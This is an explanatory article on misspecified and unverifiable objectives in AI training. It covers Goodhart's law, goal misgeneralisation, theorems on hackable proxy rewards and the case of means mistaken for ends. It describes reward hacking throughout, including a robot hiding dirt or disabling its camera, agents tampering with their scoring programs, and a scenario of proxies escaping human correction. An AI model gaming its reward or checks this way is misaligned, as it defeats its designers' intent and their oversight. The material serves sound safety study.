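# Misspecified and unverifiable objectives in goal-directed AI systems

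## What is the difference between a wrong objective and one that cannot be checked?

The designers of an AI system have to specify what counts as success and then find out whether the system achieved it. An objective is misspecified if it differs from what the designers want, so a system can achieve it and still not do what they wanted. An objective is unverifiable if nobody can reliably judge whether a system has achieved it with the time and resources available during training or use. Such an objective may be exactly the right one, but the designers cannot distinguish a system that achieves it from one that only seems to.

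Both problems are older than computers. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare misspecification to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, and to the problem economists study when one person delegates a task to another whose incentives differ. Machine learning makes the difficulty worse because the target usually has to be a number.

### How a system gets its objective

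In machine learning, an agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, and its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by using a reward, a number supplied by the designers and meant to go up when the agent does well. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. For an agent that plays a video game, the reward may be the score.

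Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through this kind of training too, after they have learned to predict text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the process down as follows. At step $t$ the state $s_t$ is the prompt together with everything the model has written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ with the highest expected total reward:

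$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $r_t$ is the reward $r$ that the model earns at step $t$, and $H$ is the maximum length of a response. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the responses that the policy might write. In many set-ups $r$ is zero at every token but the last, which receives a single score for the whole answer. The formula has no term for what the designers want, so their aims can influence the model only through $r$. Pan and colleagues observe that the main training methods differ much more in what $r$ means than in the algorithm that maximises it.

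The reward $r$ can come from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Rudner and Toner describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these comparisons. Labellers watched two videos and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. They had to recognise a backflip but not define one, and the reward rose for whatever looked right on video. Because human labels are expensive, developers also use another AI model to do the rating, which brings that model's biases into the reward, such as a preference for its own outputs.

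For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checks are consistent and take few resources, but they are possible only where somebody can write the program.

The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts a system as goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. This test doesn't require the system to have wishes or consciousness. For example, two programs might play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through the possible continuations for the best move and the other by looking its move up in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly,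 while the table program loses to almost anyone. The distinction is rough, because the essay concedes that it has no theory of which goals should count, and any behaviour at all maximises the goal "do exactly this". It still shows why the topic matters for agents in particular, because a goal-directed system keeps pursuing its objective, flaws included, in situations that its designers never considered.

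### The division of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents with machine learning systems by where in the design process things went wrong. In some accidents the designer has specified the wrong formal objective, one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In others the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but cannot afford to do so often. The system then extrapolates badly from the few verdicts it gets. (Their remaining category, accidents in which the objective is fine but the training data or the model is not, comes up again below under goal misgeneralisation.)

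The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean. If the designer notices that a well-cleaned office goes with high bleach consumption and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimises it. A designer can also go wrong by leaving something out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path.

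Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes and cannot all be blamed on careless designers. For instance, an office robot's camera shows only part of the office, so any reward computed from the camera is a partial measure from the start.

The same robot illustrates an objective that is correct but takes too long to check every time. The robot should throw away things that belong to nobody, such as stray sweet wrappers, and put aside things that somebody may want back, such as stray mobile phones. Its owners can check whether it does this by asking people in the office if they have lost anything, but they cannot ask after every item. More generally, the designers might want the robot to do whatever a user would be happy with after inspecting the result for several hours, but training takes a great many episodes, and no user can spend that long on each.

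An objective is unverifiable if a sound evaluation exists but takes too many resources, or if an evaluator could not judge the result however many resources they had. The phrase "too expensive to evaluate" describes only the first case, but the second may apply to much of the work that AI agents now do.

### A question that separates them

The intent is what designers or users want from the system, whether or not they have written it down. The objective is the stated or coded target that they train or tell the system to pursue. Rudner and Toner make the same distinction between the "ideal specification" and the "design specification". For example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug promptly and without breaking anything, but codes a formula that penalises slowness, a wrong final position and closeness to other objects. The objective is misspecified if some behaviour satisfies it but not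 the intent.

Suppose a system earns a high score by doing something its designers deplore when they learn of it. Would an evaluator who saw and understood everything the system did, and applied the objective exactly as stated, still approve?

The difference is whether a patient evaluator who checked everything would still pass the bad behavior as meeting the objective. If she would, the objective is wrong. A robot whose objective is to see no messes meets it by turning its camera off, and more scrutiny doesn't change that. If she would not, the objective stands and the check is at fault, because real evaluators passed something that doesn't meet the objective. This happens when a robot whose objective is to leave the office clean sweeps dirt under the rug and evaluators don't look there.

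Whether a failure comes from a wrong objective or a failed check depends on which statement of the objective one uses. Designers may say that a robot's objective is a clean office, but train it on whether the user seems happy on walking in, and the robot may then sweep dirt under the rug. If the objective is "a clean office", the check failed because it missed the dirt. If the objective is the reward in the code, the objective was wrong, since the user did seem happy. Both diagnoses are correct, and a good deal of confusion in discussions of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the intent) seems to come from not specifying which statement is meant. When the stated and coded objectives differ, one has to ask about each separately.

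### How success escapes a check

Checking an objective can be too expensive, which is the reason the 2016 paper gives, or too slow. It takes a year or two to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, which is too late for a training algorithm that needs its reward within minutes. More money helps with the expense but does little to shorten the delay.

Other facts stay hidden no matter how long the evaluator waits. An evaluator who sees only the finished report does not know which experiments the agent ran but left out, just as the office robot's camera does not show the far side of the desk.

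Some work is hard to check because it is beyond the evaluator's competence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models judge solutions written by language models, and found that the tasks fell into an easier-to-verify cluster and a harder one. For the harder cluster, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The paper connects this with an earlier finding that models can improve themselves on Sudoku but not on recalling facts. A completed Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules, but nothing in a stated date of birth shows whether it is correct, so the evaluator has to know the date already. This difference comes from the tasks rather than the models, so it should hold for human evaluators too.

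Finally, a task may have no agreed answer. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, advises task writers to reject a task like "make this game more fun" because its grading is subjective. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally distinguishes three kinds of task. In a fully verifiable task, the input alone determines the correct output. In an "ideally verifiable" task, an extra piece of evidence, called a certificate, settles whether an answer is correct, with the same result for every evaluator. These tasks resemble the problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to confirm. In an unverifiable task, the set of correct answers varies with the evaluator.

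That paper uses "unverifiable" only for the last case. The broader usage, which covers all five obstacles, makes sense for training, where the verdict is missing whichever obstacle is the cause. But the obstacles differ in their remedies. A larger budget or a better-informed evaluator may overcome most of them to some extent, whereas a task without an agreed answer first needs a decision about whose answer counts. The diagnostic question also fails for such a task, since two patient and perfectly informed evaluators could give opposite verdicts.

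Checkability comes in degrees. Many tasks fall between the Sudoku grid and the fun game. They can be checked, but checking them is slow, expensive or prone to error.

### Two tasks and four cases

Suppose a program sometimes loses its users' saved data. An agent receives the code and a bug report, and automatic tests grade its repair. The intent is that no user loses data again, while the objective, as coded, is that the tests pass. This objective is very easy to check, because the tests run quickly and, if well built, give the same result every time. But they may cover one sequence of events that destroys data and miss another. An agent that repairs only the tested sequence fully meets the objective, and even a patient evaluator applying that objective would have to approve the repair.

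A good repair can also fail the tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) examined 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of bug-fixing problems with test suites. Each task had a disputed requirement in its tests. In 51 of them (15%), the disputed test concerned behaviour that the task description does not determine, so an agent that follows the description exactly can still fail. Because the sample included only disputed cases, this figure does not measure how common the fault is in SWE-bench as a whole.

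By contrast, suppose someone asks an agent to judge whether a research plan is sound, meaning that the proposed study, properly carried out, would answer its question. The stated objective matches the intent well, but the agent's verdict is hard to check. A careful review takes an expert days, and competent experts disagree. Running the study may take a year, and even then a good or disappointing result does not show whether the plan was sound. If the plan is at the edge of a field, few people may be qualified to judge it.

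The two properties vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Evaluators can check it | Evaluators cannot reliably check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective matches the intent** | Complete a Sudoku grid according to the rules | Judge whether a research plan is sound |
| **Objective differs from the intent** | Repair a data-loss bug, where success means that a given set of tests passes | Write the research plan that will gather the most citations over twenty years |

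The citation example has both faults. Papers are cited for being fashionable as well as for being sound, and the count comes two decades late. Correcting one fault would not correct the other.

*Good Benchmarks* likewise lists "verifiable" and "well-specified" as separate requirements. Its rule of thumb for the latter is that two experts who read the task description should write checking programs such that whoever passes one would pass the other. This test catches ambiguity but not a clear description of the wrong thing, since both experts would encode the same mistake. A task can therefore be well-specified in that sense and misspecified in the sense used here.

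The best-known stories about AI systems that cheat belong in the lower left cell. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing game that learned to circle in a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race. They add that people usually notice failures this crude well before deploying the system. That is because the intent was also easy to check by looking at the screen. A wrong objective is much more dangerous when nobody can easily check whether the system is doing what was intended.

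### How an unverifiable objective becomes a misspecified one

A training algorithm cannot use feedback it never receives, so designers who want something uncheckable tend to train on a measurable proxy instead. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. Nobody can inspect the office for hours after every episode, so the designers check something quicker, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. This proxy makes training practical but brings back reward hacking, because the robot can now earn reward by hiding dirt, which the thorough inspection would have penalised.

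Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants, which Rudner and Toner discuss as a case of misspecification, fits the same pattern. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but it could not know when hiring how well a candidate would perform, and it would never find out for those it turned away. The developers trained the tool on the CVs of people Amazon had already hired, which in effect made the objective "resembles past hires". After several months, engineers found that it gave lower ratings to CVs containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The developers chose this wrong objective because they could not check the right one, a reason that the code alone does not reveal.

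*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extends this step to society at large. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot rely on trial and error, because the attempts produce no clear result to learn from. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. In each case the measurable aim is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap by searching enormous numbers of strategies for whatever improves the measure. In this scenario, people at first notice when a proxy fails and patch it. As the systems grow more complex, patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and comes to depend on trial and error against some further measure. Eventually, police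 forces keep reported crime low by suppressing complaints, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

Christiano offers this as a picture of what failure would look like if it happened, and in the discussion below the post he says that his median outcome is that people avoid catastrophe. The post reports no experiments. The weakest step in its argument is probably the last, from proxies that diverge from what people want to a society that cannot correct them. Carl Shulman objects in the same discussion that people with fairly well-behaved AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, agrees that the original leaves this step unclear and tries to explain it. Among other things, he points to competition, which puts any company or government that gives up a profitable proxy alone at a disadvantage,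 and to honest doubt about whether anything is wrong while the measured quantities keep improving. A wrong proxy can also be the best option available. In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah notes that a biased algorithm that lowers both crime and costs might still be preferable, on reflection, to the biased human institution it replaces.

The earlier steps in the argument don't depend on speculation about society, and they apply directly to the research plan. Suppose designers who cannot check whether a plan is sound write a marking scheme that requires it to state a hypothesis, include a control group and discuss earlier work. Each item is checkable, but an unsound plan can satisfy all of them. The marking scheme is therefore a wrong objective by the diagnostic question, and the natural response is to write a better one. But to know whether the new scheme is better, the designers would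 have to tell sound plans from unsound ones, and they used a marking scheme because they couldn't do that.

### When the objective is right and the system learns another

Goal misgeneralisation looks much like both failures from the outside but has a different cause. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it, roughly, as a system competently pursuing a different goal in a new situation, despite having received correct feedback throughout training. That goal fitted the training situations as well as the intended one.

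In their main example, an agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gets positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that takes a wrong order. The agent followed it past all obstacles and collected more and more negative reward, although it could observe the reward along the way. It would have scored better by doing nothing. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They class that as a capability failure because no coherent goal describes the agent's behaviour.

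A patient evaluator applying the objective would condemn the anti-expert's route, so the objective is not at fault. The check is not at fault either, because the actual reward penalized the route at every wrong sphere. The fault lies in what the agent had learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

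The two problems need different remedies. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could also collect shields, which gave protection but no reward. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, and when these agents later played for 200 steps, they kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on all 200 steps. More varied training fixed the problem without changing the reward, but it would not help a robot whose reward depends on seeing no dirt. General improvements can even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a system with a biased picture of the reward will plan more competently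 towards the wrong goal if it gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

In a real system the causes can be hard to tell apart, and they can occur together. The same paper mentions that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained from human ratings, gave competent answers to questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. One conjecture is that this was goal misgeneralisation, with the model having learned to be informative when its developers meant it to be helpful and harmless. Alternatively, the reward may have been misspecified. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what reward such answers received, or would have received, during training.

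## Why does pursuing a slightly wrong objective harder make results worse?

People check that a proxy reward closely matches true value (how well an outcome serves the intent) on ordinary outcomes, but optimisation searches for extraordinary ones. A very high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system has done nearly as well as it could. The more outcomes the system can search through, and the more strictly it selects by score, the more the result depends on outcomes where score and true value disagree.

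### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. The simplest, called regressional, occurs because any imperfect score is partly true value and partly error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. For example, a laboratory that trains a thousand versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a short test will probably keep a version that was both good and lucky, and its score on a fresh test will be lower.

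To put numbers on this, suppose that each option has a true value $G$ and a measurement error $E$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is $M = G + E$. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true value, so the expected true value of an option with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\, m = \frac{m}{2}$$

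An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is, on average, measurement error. About one option in 59 scores that high. Someone who could see true values and picked the top one in 59 would get options worth at least 2.1. With a better measure, whose error had a variance of only 1/4, an option that scored 3 would have an expected true value of 2.4.

In this example, though, more selection still helps. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, so the designers are right to take the highest-scoring option, even if its true value falls short of its score. Normally distributed errors of this kind cannot explain why results would get worse.

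Pursuing a slightly wrong objective harder can make results worse through the extremal mechanism, which operates when the relationship between score and true value changes outside the range in which people observed it. Suppose labellers compare chatbot answers of 50 to 300 words and mostly prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. A reward model that fits a straight line to their choices will predict well within that range, but training against it may push answers to 3,000 words, far longer than readers want. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute some of these failures to a model that is too simple, like the straight line, and others to a real change in how the world behaves beyond some boundary.

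Both of these mechanisms can occur when someone only selects among existing options. The causal mechanism begins when someone intervenes, and it can occur even if the measurements are perfect. For example, careful programmers tend to write long, detailed notes on their changes and make fewer mistakes, so long notes predict good code. If a developer rewards a coding agent for long notes, the agent will write them, but its code will not improve because the reward affects only the notes and not the carefulness that produced both.

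In the adversarial mechanism, another party with different aims exploits the measure. If a company screens job applications with a language model and applicants learn which phrases raise their scores, those with the weakest records have the most to gain from adding them. Sometimes the incentive creates the opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant name this effect after a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The office robot that makes messes in order to clean them up behaves similarly.

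### When selection disappoints and when it does harm

A normal distribution rarely produces very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens when such errors are more common. Their proxy is again true value plus an independent error. They keep only the top-scoring fraction of options and examine how score and true value relate within that fraction as it shrinks.

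With normal errors, the correlation within the top fraction falls extremely slowly towards zero, and the expected true value keeps rising. With exponentially distributed errors and a true value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected true value rises to a plateau, where stricter selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

The strong version, in which stricter selection does harm, appears when errors follow a power law. The frequency of such errors falls so slowly with their size that enormous ones occasionally occur. If the true value again lies between 0 and 1, its expected level first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to where it would be with no selection. This happens because an option can clear a very high bar only with an enormous error. Such errors are almost as common among worthless options as among excellent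 ones, so clearing the bar is almost no evidence of true value.

Among options that clear the bar, a higher score is even a slight sign of lower true value, because the larger a power-law error has to be to clear the bar, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the bar is 10 and the density of errors falls with the fifth power of their size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula then gives an average score of 13 for options that clear the bar with a true value of 1, and 13.3 for those with a true value of 0.

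If true value can also be extremely large, the outcome depends on whether true value or the proxy's error has the thicker tail, meaning it produces extreme values more often. If true value does, the highest scores come mainly from excellent outcomes, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. Stronger selection eventually makes results worse if the error has the thicker tail, but the harm may appear only at extreme scores. In one calculation, the error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of true value's, and the harm appeared only in about the top one in four million outcomes, so a test on a million outcomes would probably have missed it.

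A high overall correlation between the proxy and the true value is therefore only weak assurance that selecting hard on the proxy will give good results. As a rough guide for errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the options to about the top half, and 0.99 to the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

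If the error is independent of true value, selecting for a high score cannot do worse on average than picking at random, because options with higher true value are more likely to score above any given threshold. Very strict selection can still lose the gains from moderate selection. Without independence, this guarantee no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but the most extreme errors are most common among the worst outcomes. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls without bound. An agent that tampers with its own scoring program would produce this kind of error, because the tampering is bad in itself and allows an arbitrarily high score.

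El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift what the user wants. The proxy correctly represented the user's underlying taste but underestimated how strongly past content would influence them. Over 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the recommender, proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting by true value reached 56,539, whereas the setting with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, less than 2% of what was possible. The authors do not regard this toy example as strong evidence about real recommenders. It does show that feedback between a system and its users can be enough to produce the effect, without anyone assuming a power law at the start. (The results also change when training penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which comes up below in the comparison of maximising and generative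 systems.)

### When the objective leaves something out

One reason the largest errors would occur in bad outcomes is that the objective omits something people value, which competes for resources with the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation by treating the state of the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each attribute, and each has a lowest possible level. The attributes share limited resources, so raising any of them uses some up. The system receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

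Their example is another recommender system, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, since community well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

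Under the model's assumptions, if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have reached the proxy's maximum.

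Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical treatment of this model, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below 0, and true value is $x + y$. The resource constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so each further unit of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that the world starts with 3 of each, which does not use up all the resources, and that a system maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. It can first spend what is left over. Happiness rises to 3.58 and true value rises from 6 to 6.58. From then on, the system can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, and it continues until happiness is 4.25 and beauty is 0. True value has fallen to 4.25, well below the starting point. The last unit of beauty bought less than 0.08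 units of happiness, but the system makes even that trade, because beauty counts for nothing in its objective.

True value can rise even when an attribute is driven to its minimum. If the same world starts with 2 of each attribute, for example, its true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some further assumptions, are enough to ensure this. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level,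 whichever algorithm is used.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it holds in the two-attribute example even when the world starts with 2 of each attribute and the system makes it better. The theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall far enough, but in that example it can't. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower bound, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

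His replacement, Actual Balance, compares the end state directly with the present. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the example, this holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute but not if it starts with 2. Together with the result about minimised attributes, the condition implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition nearly assumes its conclusion, but this also makes it useful in practice, because designers can ask whether anything missing from the objective matters so much that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing it. For most objectives an AI agent might pursue on a large scale, the answer is probably yes.

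### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Perhaps designers could find a simplified objective with a guarantee that raising it never lowers true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

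$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable over a set of policies if no switch from one policy to another in the set raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Two kinds of proxy always meet this condition but are of little use. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same reward, so changing policy cannot raise it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so finding one is as hard as specifying the true ranking.

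Other unhackable proxies exist if the system has few options. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Skalse and colleagues' intuition is that leaving things out of a proxy is safe only if they matter less, taken together, than any single thing included.

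The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic one time in ten and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (0.1 versus 1).

This is an instance of the paper's main result. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), every unhackable pair of reward functions is either equivalent or contains a trivial one. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Randomising lets a policy adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when the set includes only policies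 that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial and non-equivalent unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out. The paper also applies the test for unhackability to agents that plan with a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. A slight error in that model can do the same kind of damage as a slightly wrong objective, because the agent can rank a worse policy above a better one even if its reward is exactly right. The paper finds this essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and limiting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem.

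The theorem implies that developers training real systems cannot expect to find a simplified reward that is safe to optimise without limit over all policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and that they should validate a trained policy before deploying it rather than rely on its reward.

But the theorem shows only that a bad step exists somewhere among the policies, not that a training algorithm will take it. The definition of hackability also counts policies that do very well on the true objective but poorly on the proxy. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody needs to worry that it will learn to do this during training. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments with hand-built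 proxies in which reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings, although presumably all nine proxies were hackable by this strict definition.

The definition is also too strict to help developers choose between proxies, since an excellent reward model and a terrible one both fail it. Weaker guarantees may be more useful. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the proxy. This addresses whether optimising the proxy has made things worse than the reference, which is what a developer most needs to know. It leaves open whether some third policy would be better.

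### Means mistaken for ends

Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a common small error, which is to treat something people want as a means (an instrumental goal) as something they want for its own sake (a terminal goal). The paper gives an environment in which this error leads to the worst possible result. An assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream cannot tell from this whether she enjoys vegetables or puts up with them for her health. If it treats the vegetables as an end, it will keep serving them when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

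The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move to the instrumental state has a small probability of succeeding at each step. In the instrumental state, the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

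Suppose the terminal reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. The best policy is to always move on, which takes 102 steps per full round on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a proxy is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives +5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. A proxy reward of +1 would have led to the same behaviour, even though that is an error of only 2 points and the terminal reward is 100.

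The error here is small, but the agent can collect extra reward from it at every step, whereas it can reach the real goal only occasionally. Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make this possible: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state that leads towards them is easy to stay in but yields much less than the average reward. In a 1998 experiment they cite, a simulated cyclist received reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived.

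Learning the reward from human choices does not remove the problem, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. The standard method assumes they judge only the reward in the clips they compare. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose by expected future reward, the method learns that expectation and treats it as the reward. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not help. They report that agents trained in roughly this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the route to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because a human player would be about to make progress.

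One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer periods. If the AI learns its reward from transcripts of such sessions, it may get reward for the one-minute exercises. It gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so it could get the most reward by repeating the short exercises and never completing the treatment.

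The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their formal definition of the confusion to be too restrictive for real settings. It is unknown how often this confusion does serious harm in practice, but its cause is specific enough to suggest a remedy. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that assumes people judge a clip by its rewards plus what they expect afterwards, and estimates the two separately.

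### What the models take for granted

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that a system can vary each attribute freely within its resources. Real systems choose actions, and one action usually affects many things people care about. A weak recommender can increase watch time only by finding videos people like, so their satisfaction rises too. To increase watch time without increasing satisfaction, it would have to predict viewers well enough to find videos they can't stop watching but later regret. The model also makes trade-offs unavoidable by assuming that improving any attribute uses up shared resources. In reality, improving one attribute often helps another, as when making a program clearer also makes it easier to get right.

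If valued things are hard to separate, a proxy can be slightly wrong and still be good enough, but the tolerable error shrinks as systems become more capable. Proxies may improve as well, particularly if the systems that optimise them also get better at learning what people want. Whether they improve fast enough is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorem. Neth is wary of relying on correlations between attributes, because they may vanish under optimisation pressure. The objection that valued things are hard to separate seems right about many present systems, and it undermines the claim that every incomplete proxy must fail. But because the tolerable error shrinks with capability, a proxy's good record with one system is poor evidence that it will work with a more capable one.

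These models also point to possible remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy is safe if the system can hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes to which true value is currently most and least sensitive. Neth objects that this revision requires people to measure true value and every attribute, which is often hard or impossible. Holding the omitted attributes constant is difficult for a similar reason.

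Neth considers it more plausible to follow a less demanding rule of pursuing the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. People then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell, he acknowledges, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes. In his two-attribute world, somebody would have to notice the loss of beauty while measured happiness was still going up.

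## What have AI agents done when their success test was faulty?

Most well-documented cases of misspecified objectives come from tasks judged by a game score, a set of software tests or a benchmark's answer key, because faults in these checks are comparatively easy to notice. Designers can look at how an agent got its score and then repair the check. The recent cases come mainly from agents that write software.

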